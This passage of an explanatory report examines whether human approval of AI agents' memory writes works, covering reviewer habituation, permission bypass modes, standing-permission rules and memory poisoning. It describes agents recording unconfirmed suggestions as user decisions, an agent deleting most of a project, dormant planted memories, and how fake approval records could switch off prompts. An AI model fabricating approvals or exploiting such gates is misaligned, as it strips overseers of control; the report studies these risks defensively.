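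Yu and colleagues favour habituation over a reasonable increase in trust as the explanation, arguing that a trusting reviewer would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. This is unconvincing, because trusting a colleague is a good reason to check their work less. Reviewers also usually have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they reject it, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read every line. The study also has no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. All the agents were updated during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

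### Lessons from security warnings

Researchers have studied inattention to warnings for much longer than they have studied AI agents. Android phones used to list an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or location, before installing it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. About 17% of each group paid attention to the list. According to slides by a co-author, Egelman (2012), 42% of the laboratory participants were unaware that permissions existed.

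This study measured attention at one point in time, so it doesn't show a decline, although people often cite it as evidence of habituation. Users who don't know that a permission list exists haven't judged its contents harmless. They may have learned to ignore it over many installations, or they may never have noticed it. Similarly, some users may click past an approval prompt without ever learning what they are deciding.

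Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, found signs that people carry habits from one kind of dialog to another. They showed a consent request to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in 12 versions that varied the wording and the buttons. Users accepted more often when the request looked more like a software licence agreement, the long text people accept to install a program. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice reduced acceptance. They conclude that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything similar. They did not observe that training, but inferred it from the effect of the resemblance, with supporting data on how long people took and whether they opened the help page. If they are right, reviewers bring old habits to a new memory gate with a familiar "Approve" button. This might also help explain why Anthropic's testers did so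 badly at the start of their sessions.

Brain imaging gives the clearest evidence for habituation as a separate process. Anderson, Kirwan, Vance and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people while they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in the visual-processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and continued to fall with later ones. Two warnings are too few to tire anyone or teach them much about how often warnings are false, so the early drop suggests habituation. But the scans measured attention, not catch rates, and a familiar picture needs less processing, so someone can see it with little effort and still make the right decision.

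In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran two longer experiments. The first combined brain imaging with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention fell over the week but partly recovered between days. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw permission warnings as they did so. Their adherence to the warnings fell substantially. This experiment comes closest to an approval gate because it followed the same people making real choices. It can't fully separate habituation from learning, since people who ignored a warning without harm also gained some evidence about the warnings.

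Both papers tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance, such as colour or layout, each time they are shown. Attention fell more slowly with these warnings, and in the field experiment adherence dropped less and was still high after three weeks. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for months. A memory reviewer might see as many prompts in a day as a phone user sees in a year, and could get used to the variations too. Changing a prompt's appearance also doesn't help a reviewer who reads the prompt but can't tell whether the proposed memory is true.

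Well-designed warnings can hold people's attention in ordinary use. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed data that the browsers Firefox and Chrome sent back on more than 25 million warnings. When a warning was about malware or phishing (a site that imitates a trusted one to steal passwords), users continued past it a tenth of the time in Firefox and a quarter of the time in Chrome. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify that a connection is secure. They continued past 70% of Chrome's SSL warnings, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

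Design seems to explain part of why Chrome users continued past SSL warnings more often than Firefox users. Chrome let users past its warning with one click, while Firefox required three, according to TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings*. Firefox also showed a picture of a policeman and called the site "untrusted". The two browsers also have different users, which could account for some of the difference. Google later tested six designs in Chrome, across 130,754 displays, including a copy of Firefox's warning. Fewer people continued past the copy than past Chrome's own warning, but more did than in Firefox itself.

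A browser shows a malware warning when it has found something suspicious, and most pages load without one. An approval gate that asks about every memory write shows the same prompt for "User prefers DD/MM/YYYY" as for an instruction to skip tests. High adherence to malware warnings therefore supports selective prompts, but gives little reason to expect similar adherence when a gate asks about everything. Extra clicks are also little burden when a warning appears once a month. At 1,000 writes a day, two extra clicks per write would add 2,000 clicks a day, and reviewers could start making those automatically too.

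### Does the same decline apply to memory?

Memory entries are easier to review than commands because people can usually understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports from users of AI agents, counts 31 in which approval prompts were uninformative. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so an approver could read the whole prompt and learn almost nothing. If a memory entry says "The user has approved deployments without tests", the user can at least recognise when the claim is wrong.

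An experiment with actions described in everyday language gave much better results than Anthropic's. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. One group of 34 approved or denied each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The group blocked 59.6% of these, although its members spent an average of only 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about 8 seconds each. Most participants allowed one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%.

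The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% can't all be attributed to readability. Yan's participants had just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take, so the subject was fresh in their minds. More than a third of the actions they saw should have been blocked, and harmful memory entries are probably much rarer. The session also ended after 18 actions, well before the fiftieth prompt, where Anthropic's testers did worst. The result suggests that people can make reasonable decisions quickly when they understand the request, but it doesn't show that they would keep doing so over a longer series.

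Timing also makes it easier to stay attentive when reviewing memory writes. A practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, whereas a staged memory write can wait. If one agent makes 20 writes a day, the fiftieth request arrives on the third day, after two nights in which the reviewer's attention can partly recover. But with fifty such agents, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each entry reaches the fiftieth in 17 minutes.

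The main reason to expect worse results for memory is the lack of feedback. Someone who approves a command that deletes the wrong folder may find out within minutes, and will probably read the next few prompts carefully. If they approve the deployment entry and a release fails months later, they may blame the agent, the code or a colleague before they think of the entry. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the 12 developers interviewed typically checked an agent's memory only when results went wrong.

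Habituation grows when a stimulus repeats without consequence, and for memory even a harmful approval has no consequence that the reviewer can see at the time. The same delay undermines the reasonable decision. A reviewer can learn only from the harm they discover, so the rate they experience is

$$\hat{h} = q \times h$$

where $q$ is the share of harmful entries that they eventually trace back to an approval. If 1 entry in 50 is harmful and the reviewer traces 1 in 10 of those, experience will suggest a rate of 1 in 500. Someone who put that figure into the earlier calculation would value reading at a tenth of what it was worth. They could be rested, attentive and logical, and still stop reading too soon.

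The harm from a bad memory entry and a bad command is harder to compare. The entry can influence many sessions, while the command runs once. But some commands destroy things permanently, whereas a user who finds a bad entry can delete it, although that doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it.

A memory entry can also be easy to read and still be false. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what Hermes and another agent, OpenJarvis, had stored after processing past conversations. When the agents stored suggestions that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. If the deployment entry began as such a suggestion, a reviewer skimming it could not tell from the wording. A false memory can look exactly like a true one, whereas a dangerous command often contains something that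 an expert can spot, such as an instruction to delete.

*MemoSync* also comes closest to a direct test. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which a coding agent proposes new memory entries and changes to old ones, and stores only those the developer accepts. They compared it with automatic memory and with a shared text file, with 44 people using each. Participants built parts of two web applications over four sessions, which took a median of 131 minutes in total. After each session, they rated from 0 to 100% how closely every stored entry matched what they wanted the agent to remember. The contents scored 88.0% with *MemoSync*, 77.6% with automatic memory and 66.2% with the text file.

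The *MemoSync* group averaged 25 control actions, such as approvals, edits and changes to where an entry applied, while the other groups averaged fewer than one. The *MemoSync* group still didn't report a higher workload than the others, and the statistical tests ruled out a difference larger than medium size. At this volume, then, people can actively manage memory without finding it a burden.

But 25 actions in about two hours is only about one every five minutes, far from 50 prompts in a session. The participants also knew after the first session that they would have to rate the stored entries again, which gave them a reason to pay attention that ordinary users don't have. Zhang and colleagues didn't plant harmful entries or measure how many participants caught. Their main score depends on the participants' own judgement, so a false entry that someone believed would have counted as a success.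 The system also had features besides approval requests, such as showing which entries the agent was using, so the study can't isolate the effect of the approval step. *What should AI forget?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on privacy rather than entry-by-entry approval, in which 15 people compared standing rules that keep sensitive conversations out of memory with controls for managing memory afterwards.

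Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 people before building *MemoSync*, and all 12 wanted the agent to ask for confirmation before writing to memory. Nine developers later used the finished system in their own work for a week. Some valued being consulted but wanted fewer repeated confirmations. One had told the agent to use a particular style for naming variables, and thought it should have stored the preference without asking again.

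## What do people do when there are too many requests?

The developer who wanted *MemoSync* to store a naming style without asking again wanted a standing permission, a rule that automatically accepts future requests of a given kind. Other people turn the requests off altogether. Both choices remove more oversight than approving without reading does. A reviewer who skims may still notice a strange entry now and then, but even a careful reviewer can't catch one that a standing permission accepts.

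No figures seem to exist on how often people leave a memory gate in this way. The evidence comes from coding agents, where the requests are about commands and files.

### How many people stop answering requests

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, and an allow-rule lets matching commands run without an approval prompt.

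Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. It considers the two practically equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere too. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited access, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half did.

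Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes both people who turned off all prompts and people who may have exempted only one harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions rather than people, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have been fairly safe because the agent was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Several of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention when the agent works in one.

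The 97% approval rate from the same post covers only the prompts that people still saw. Commands that match an allow-rule don't produce a prompt, so they aren't counted. A memory gate's approval rate would likewise leave out any writes that users had exempted from review. If they exempted half of all writes, the approval rate for the other half could stay the same.

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

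### What goes wrong when nobody is asked

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports about 13 coding tools, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and the other 25 involved uninformative prompts.

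One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. That was a sensible reason, but the protection stayed off after the reason no longer applied, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These numbers don't measure how dangerous it is to turn prompts off. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. That similarity is weak evidence that bypassing adds little risk, because the two figures cover different products and periods, and people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where programmers post faults in software, so they probably overrepresent technical users and problems that are easy to see.

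In 83% of the reports that indicated whether the user had noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately and could then turn the prompts back on. Someone who turns off a memory gate may see no sign of harm for months.

The way a tool words its options also affects how much permission people grant. In an example from the study, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displays a long script and offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting the offer is the quickest way to avoid another prompt, but it permits a whole class of edits when the user only wanted to change one word.

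### Offering people a smaller "always"

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would choose narrower permissions if a prompt offered them. They built ConLeash, which checks an agent's requests to outside tools such as email and file search. An ordinary "Always Allow" covers a whole tool, so a user who permits a search of the sales folder also permits a later search of every private file. ConLeash instead offers to allow searches of only the current file or its folder.

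A language model first describes each request in four parts:

$$\varphi = \langle l_i,\ l_o,\ \tau,\ E \rangle$$

Here $l_i$ is where the data comes from, $l_o$ is where it goes, $\tau$ is how sensitive it is, and $E$ is what the request does, such as reading or writing. Fixed rules then compare the description with what the user has already approved. A new request goes through without a prompt only if

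$$\varphi_{\text{new}} \sqsubseteq \varphi_{\text{approved}}$$

which means that it is no broader than the approved one in any of the four parts. Permission to read the sales folder therefore doesn't cover deleting from it.

Sixteen people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts, in sessions of about an hour that used recorded agent requests. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash then accepted 41.9% of requests without prompting them. These figures show that people use narrow permissions when they are easy to grant, and that such permissions can remove many prompts, but they don't measure how often people catch bad requests.

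Before the test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Yet they rarely chose "Always Allow" for the ordinary prompts in the test. A researcher moderated each session by video call, which may have made participants more cautious than usual. The sample was also small and came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn.

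In a separate test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and found 291 requests that went beyond what the user had previously authorised. Tool-wide permissions could not catch any of them, because one click on "Always Allow" accepts every later request to that tool. ConLeash caught 278, but the researchers labelled the requests using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours their system. A request that crosses a boundary also isn't always harmful.

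### How ten approvals become a rule

ConLeash users choose each permission themselves, but some software infers permissions from past approvals. For example, memorywire has an optional learning loop that tracks which patterns the reviewer always approves or rejects. After $N$ consistent decisions, it starts to accept matching writes automatically. Munirathinam doesn't give a value for $N$ or say what counts as a pattern.

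Suppose that $N$ is 10 and that the software groups writes by agent and subject. A release agent then proposes these entries over several weeks:

| Write | Proposed entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The user approved the release of version 4.1" | The reviewer reads it and approves |
| 2–8 | Similar notes about seven later releases | The reviewer glances at them and approves |
| 9 | "The user approved a release before the translations were ready" | The reviewer approves without reading |
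| 10 | "The user approved a home-page correction without tests" | The reviewer approves without reading |
| 11 | "The user has approved deployments without tests" | The software accepts it without asking |

The first ten entries may all be true. But the reviewer decided only on those ten, and the operator only turned on a feature meant to reduce prompts. The agent can now record permissions about releases without review, though nobody decided that it should.

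Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and approving requests because they were rushing to deliver something, and 20.6% of survey respondents said they approve by default. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general. But the warning applies even if only some approvals come from haste or habit, because the software can't distinguish those from the rest.

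In the same survey, 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. A learning loop could create blanket permission for them anyway, because each separate approval counts toward the ten that trigger the rule. Someone who carefully reviews harmless entries will reach ten approvals too.

Software that stops asking after $N$ approvals in a row will stop sooner for careless reviewers, whose decisions give it the least information. If a reviewer approves a share $A$ of requests, and the decisions are independent, the chance that the first $N$ are all approvals is $A^N$. For ten requests, this is 11% for someone who approves 80%, 74% for someone who approves 97%, and 100% for someone who approves everything.

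Ten careful approvals wouldn't be strong evidence either. By the earlier estimate of $1/(n+2)$, the chance that the next entry is harmful is still 1 in 12 after ten harmless entries, and it falls to 1% only after 98. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for most memory stores.

A small project shows how an automatic approval rule can reinforce itself. According to flux7's *Auto-approve from mem7*, its software approves a tool request if it finds at least three past approvals for the same agent and tool and no rejections. It then saves that decision as another approval, so it could count thousands of approvals when a person had made only three. Once the rule takes effect, matching requests normally stop reaching a person, who then has little chance to make the rejection that would end it.

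This project stores its approval records in the agents' memory service. The feature's test instructions tell users to write three made-up approvals directly into that service, after which the next request goes through without a prompt. Anything else with the same access, including an agent, could presumably do the same, and a false memory entry would then grant permission. The feature covers tool use rather than memory writes, but an approval system for memory writes would have the same weakness if it kept its approval history in the memory it protects.

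### What makes a standing permission narrow

None of this means that a person should confirm every date format. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls standing permissions a useful escape valve for routine operations. It points out that they move human judgement from each request to the moment when someone grants the permission. It advises operators to tie each one to a specific command, resource or form of request, to exclude high-risk operations or have people reconfirm them at set intervals, and to keep every permission open to audit and withdrawal. It rules out permissions for all future operations of a type. This is advice rather than experimental evidence, but it translates readily to memory:

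| | Broad permission | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any user preference | The user's date format, chosen from a fixed list |
| Source | Anything the agent has read | A message the user typed |
| Change | Add, edit, merge or delete | Set this one entry |
| Expiry | Never | After 90 days, unless the user renews it |
| Logging | A count of approvals | Each accepted entry, its source and the rule that let it in |

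Scope is the hardest of these to define, because an entry can be worded in many ways. If a rule accepts anything that looks like a preference, the agent can store "The user prefers deployments without tests". Filters that inspect the text of a coding agent's commands have a similar problem, because an agent blocked from using one deletion command can delete the file with another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 52 reports in which such filters contributed, and proposes rules about which files an agent may touch, whatever command it uses. A memory rule can set a similar limit by accepting only entries from a fixed list of date formats, none of which can authorise a deployment.

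A rule based on source works only if the software around the agent records the source. If the agent records it instead, it can label a sentence from a web page as something the user said. AWS similarly advises against giving a language model the final say on whether a request is low-risk if the model has read the untrusted material, because the material could influence its answer.

When a rule expires, the software asks about new writes again, but the entries already accepted under that rule stay in memory, so they need to expire too. ConLeash can't express even a simple time limit such as "allow for today". If the software logs the name of the rule that accepted each entry, a user who withdraws a rule can find and delete everything accepted under it. The software should also record automatic acceptances separately from human approvals, so that entries a rule accepted aren't counted as evidence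 for renewing it.

Even a narrow rule will let some harmful entries through, but it may still improve the overall result if the reviewer pays more attention to what remains. Let $c_0$ be the catch rate when a person reviews everything, $c_1$ the catch rate on the remaining requests once the rule is in place, and $u$ the share of harmful writes that the rule accepts. The rule raises the overall catch rate if

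$$(1-u)\,c_1 > c_0$$

If a rule let through 10% of harmful writes but raised the reviewer's catch rate on the rest from 5% to 17%, the overall catch rate would be about 15%, three times what it was. Those are the catch rates of Anthropic's late-session and early-session testers, and the estimate is optimistic because they come from different people. For a reviewer whose attention is already steady, the same rule would lower the catch rate but still save time. At 20 seconds per write, a rule that covered 600 of 1,000 daily writes would save 3.3 hours a day.

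Asking people to write all their rules in advance may not work well. In Yan's experiment with everyday assistant actions, one group of the 113 participants set rules beforehand. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, those rules blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the task, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when it came up.

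ConLeash offers a rule when a real request arrives, so the user has a concrete case to think about. But that is also when people most want the prompt to go away. A memory gate can offer the rule later, because a staged write doesn't hold up the agent. It could let the reviewer finish the queue first, then show which entries a proposed rule would have accepted, including any the reviewer had rejected.

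## Can a careful reviewer recognise a harmful entry?

A reviewer who is rested, reads every word and has plenty of time may still approve a harmful entry, because its wording often gives no sign of what is wrong.

### The same sentence with different histories

"The user has approved deployments without tests" could come from any of these conversations:

| What happened | The entry is |
|---|---|
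| The user told the agent to run the tests before every deployment | False |
| The agent listed several plans, one of which was to skip the tests, and the user replied "Sounds good" | Unsupported |
| The user let one release go out untested, to correct a spelling mistake | True but too broad |
| The user said in the spring that tests could wait until the product had customers, which it now has | Stale |
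| The user said last week that no deployment needs tests, and meant it | Correct |

An unsupported entry may still be true. The user who replied "Sounds good" may have meant the whole list or only the first item. A reviewer other than that user couldn't tell which from the conversation and would have to ask.

An overly broad entry, including a technical lesson, is hard to reject because the reviewer can trace it to a real event. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a security system that writes its own rules after seeing harmful behaviour. The system observed a genuine attack and stored a rule that kept blocking it, but the rule also caused a lasting availability failure, so legitimate users could no longer rely on the system. A reviewer who tested the rule only against the original attack would have approved it.

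Some entries are harmless alone but misleading together. Suppose the store holds "Corrections to the home page can go out without tests", which the user agreed to. Months later the agent proposes "The checkout form is now on the home page", which is true. If both are stored, the agent has a reason to release untested changes to the form where customers pay. A reviewer who checked each entry against its history would have been right to approve both.

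To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the new entry with everything already in memory. In a Hermes store with 25 entries, a new one forms 25 pairs and 300 groups of three with the old ones, and in a store with 1,000 entries it forms 1,000 pairs and 499,500 groups of three. Most of these combinations contain unrelated entries, so software could suggest the few worth reading, but it would have to recognise that a checkout form and a spelling correction are related.

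*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which used eight memory designs and three office-assistant scenarios, found that safety violations became more likely as the agents accumulated memory. The experiment measured the effect of accumulation in general, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from combinations of harmless entries.

### Checking an entry against its history

In the study that found wider support for many poorly cited entries, Liu and Zhao used a method they call DerivAudit. Its principle is that an entry must follow from the history available when the agent wrote it. The method splits an entry $m$ into a set $O(m)$ of everything that has to hold for the entry to be valid. The entry passes only if the evidence $E$ supports every member of the set:

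$$Y(m, E) = 1 \iff \text{every } o \in O(m) \text{ is supported by } E$$

For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved, that there was a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. A history that mentions the move and the job separately doesn't establish that reason.

This tests whether the agent recorded the history faithfully, which is a narrower question than whether the entry is safe to store. An entry that accurately repeats a user's mistake would pass. An entry that was correct when written but is wrong now would also pass, because the method excludes later events by design.

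Real errors of this kind can be small. In one of the conversations, a man named Tim said he was learning the violin and, separately, that he had been playing the piano again for about four months. The agent recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The passages it cited seemed to support this, and the error was apparent only from the wider history. In another conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, and the agent wrote that she was actively building one. The same kind of error could turn "The user is thinking about dropping the tests" into "The user is dropping the tests".

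A reviewer who searches the history for a line that contradicts an entry will usually find none. In one round of labelling, the history contradicted only four of 631 claims. Far more often, it lacked evidence for the claim, which is harder to notice than a contradiction.

Of the 400 entries, 391 received a clear label. The history supported 313 of these and did not support the other 78. Liu and Zhao then had three language models decide which entries to store. Each model first saw only the cited passages, then the wider history, and then the wider history with a list of the claims and links to check.

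| Model | What it had | Unsupported entries rejected | Supported entries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen | Wider history and list | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma | Citations | 33% | 16% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 23% | 3% |
| Gemma | Wider history and list | 41% | 6% |
| Llama | Citations | 17% | 5% |
| Llama | Wider history | 10% | 3% |
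| Llama | Wider history and list | 12% | 3% |

The models used different decision rules, so only rows for the same model can be compared fairly. Even in the best result, Gemma with the list let 46 of the 78 unsupported entries through. Its decisions would have cut the share of unsupported entries in memory from 20% to about 14%, but would also have rejected 19 good entries.

The wider history made Gemma and Llama worse at rejecting unsupported entries. A further experiment with Qwen suggests this is because more history can supply more details from which a false statement seems to follow. The researchers gave Qwen invalid entries along with scattered passages that contained plausible details, such as a violin in one place and four months in another. Qwen accepted 88% of the entries. When the researchers replaced those passages with irrelevant text of the same length, it accepted 10%.

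A careful person might notice that the four months referred to the piano. In Liu and Zhao's study, two models assigned labels separately, with a further check where they disagreed. People reviewed a sample of these labels and agreed with 96% of them. The study didn't test people approving or rejecting memory writes, but the result suggests that people can probably judge most entries if they are given the right passages. In a working system, someone has to find those passages first. The conversations also came from public benchmarks rather than from people using an agent for their own work, whose histories may include months of files and commands.

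Asking for more thorough checks can also make a reviewer reject more supported entries. When the researchers added four details to the list, all of them true, the share of supported entries that Gemma accepted fell from 93% to 3%. Llama's share fell from 97% to about 36%, while Qwen's hardly changed. People could make the same kind of error. If a reviewer confirms each true detail correctly with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of confirming all $n$ details in a true entry is $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$ and six details, as in the Hermes entry about a user's machine, the reviewer would wrongly reject about a quarter of such entries.

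Rejecting every doubtful entry is also risky. In a controlled test, giving a model a distorted entry instead of the correct one raised its failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing a correct entry raised it by 93 to nearly 100 points. The increases were this large because the researchers chose questions whose answers depended on the entry.

Approving one version of an entry doesn't ensure that the next version is sound. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rewriting, in which a model extracts and merges what it has stored. With Gemma, the share of entries whose timing had changed rose from 8% at first to 70% by the fourth round. The share that had changed a plan or a possibility into something more definite, or the reverse, rose from 16% to 78%. The set of entries also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise. Requiring approval for merges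 gives the reviewer another chance to object, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve a series of small changes that add up to a large one.

### When harmful entries are rare

A reviewer with the right evidence may still miss a harmful entry if almost every entry is good. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

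*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later research found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards. The effect also occurs when targets are more common than 1 in 100. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is only one reason those jobs are hard.

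One explanation is that people want stronger evidence before they report something rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect across experiments as a shift in this criterion. A standard model from signal detection theory shows how large the shift could be. Suppose that each memory entry leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion, which varies randomly around 0 for harmless entries and around $\delta$ for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If a missed harmful entry costs $\lambda$ times as much as a wrongly rejected harmless one, the reviewer keeps the total cost lowest by rejecting every entry whose suspicion exceeds

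$$t = \frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1-h}{\lambda h}$$

where $h$ is again the share of harmful entries. With $\delta = 2$, the model gives these results:

| Harmful share | Relative cost of a miss | Catch rate | Harmless entries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling harmful entries from harmless ones in every row. The catch rate falls from 84% to 10% only because, when harmful entries are rare, a reviewer who counts all mistakes equally does best by rejecting almost nothing. In the last row, the reviewer treats a miss as 99 times worse than a wrong rejection, which restores the catch rate. Among 1,000 writes, this reviewer would catch 8 of the 10 harmful entries but also reject about 157 harmless ones.

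Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, only short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together, so an operator shouldn't assume that a compulsory pause or a second reviewer will solve the problem. Motivation may help more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards weakened the effect, and a reviewer who will suffer from a bad entry already has some incentive to catch it. Another approach is to insert known targets into the search, much as an operator could add test entries to a review.

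Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a more hopeful explanation. They recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, a reviewer who stays attentive would avoid most such misses, but minds tend to wander during a long run of harmless entries.

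No published experiment appears to have varied the share of harmful memory entries that reviewers see, so applying any of this to memory is an inference. A weapon is visible in an X-ray image, but a reviewer may be able to find the fault in a memory entry only by checking a conversation from last month. Rarity could do more harm in memory review if it makes people stop checking the history sooner. It could also do less, because reading a sentence and thinking about it is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture.

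Some kinds of bad entry are also rarer than others. Unsupported entries were not especially rare in Liu and Zhao's sample, while planted entries are presumably far less common in most stores. In *Graded prioritisation*, when people searched for several targets at once, the rarer a target was, the more often they missed it. A reviewer watching for every kind of bad entry might likewise get good at spotting stale ones and still miss one that an attacker planted.

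### Harm long after approval

Reviewers have to decide on an entry before they see what it does. In an article republished by Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that followed 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, each over several steps. Some agents behaved normally through much of the sequence, and the attack became apparent only later. This was especially true of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour gradually or took effect only after a trigger. Evaluations that looked at one step at a time could miss both kinds.

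In some sequences, the agent's behaviour also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. Improved behaviour after a suspicious entry is therefore weak evidence that the entry was harmless. The study shows that harm can come long after the write. The article gives no rates, and the delays were simulation steps, so we can't tell how often this happens or how many weeks it takes. The study did not test human reviewers. *Hidden in Memory* also studies planted memories that can lie dormant and resurface in several later conversations.

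After an agent does something wrong, an investigator can test which memory entry caused it. *DriftGuard* (2026) discusses the direct method, which is to remove one retrieved entry at a time and run the task again. If the agent had loaded 12 entries, that takes 12 more runs. A reviewer deciding whether to approve an entry cannot run this test, because the task in which the entry will matter may not exist yet. The reviewer can only imagine such a task, for instance by asking what an agent would do with the deployment entry on the day of an urgent release.

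### What the user knows best

Some of the missing information is known only to the user. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning as it worked and seeing a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent, which could not identify the line's source. An earlier agent had apparently written it into a shared document, and the current agent corrected it.

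Ward says this has happened a few times, and he has no idea how often he has missed it. He thinks it happens without malice, because models often describe joint work with phrases such as "we decided" or "you approved", which become records when the agent saves them. He argues that such entries are worse than ordinary mistakes because agents defer to human decisions and so don't question a claim with his name on it. This is one person's experience, and he didn't test his explanation. But Ward knew at once that the entry was wrong, while a colleague reviewing it would have had little reason to object.

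The invented decision was easy for him to recognise because it was the opposite of what he wanted. If an agent had credited him with a decision he mildly agreed with, he might have accepted it as his own. Users forget what they said, and they change their minds. A link to the message in which the user made the decision would help the user, or anyone else, check the entry.

Users have no such advantage with technical lessons. Suppose an agent proposes the entry "The payment test fails at random, so a failure can be ignored". The owner of an online shop may be glad to hear it, but can't tell from experience whether the failures are random. To check, an engineer could run the test repeatedly and look at what the failures have in common.

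| Claim in the entry | Best judge | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants now | The user | Whether the wish covers every case the wording covers |
| What the user decided earlier | The user, with the original message | Whether the decision still applies |
| What another person wants or allows | That person | Whether they have the authority to allow it |
| How a program or machine behaves | Someone who can test it | Whether the test covers the conditions in the entry |
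| A fact that changes, such as a price | Whoever maintains the source | The date |

Many entries mix these kinds of claim. "The user wants to ignore the payment test because it fails at random" contains a wish that only the user can confirm and a diagnosis that an engineer should check. If the gate sends the whole sentence to the user, who approves it because the wish is accurate, the diagnosis is stored too. Splitting the entry in two would let the right person judge each part, and the user might change their mind once the engineer finds out why the test fails.

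## Do the agent's own reasons and summaries make people approve more?

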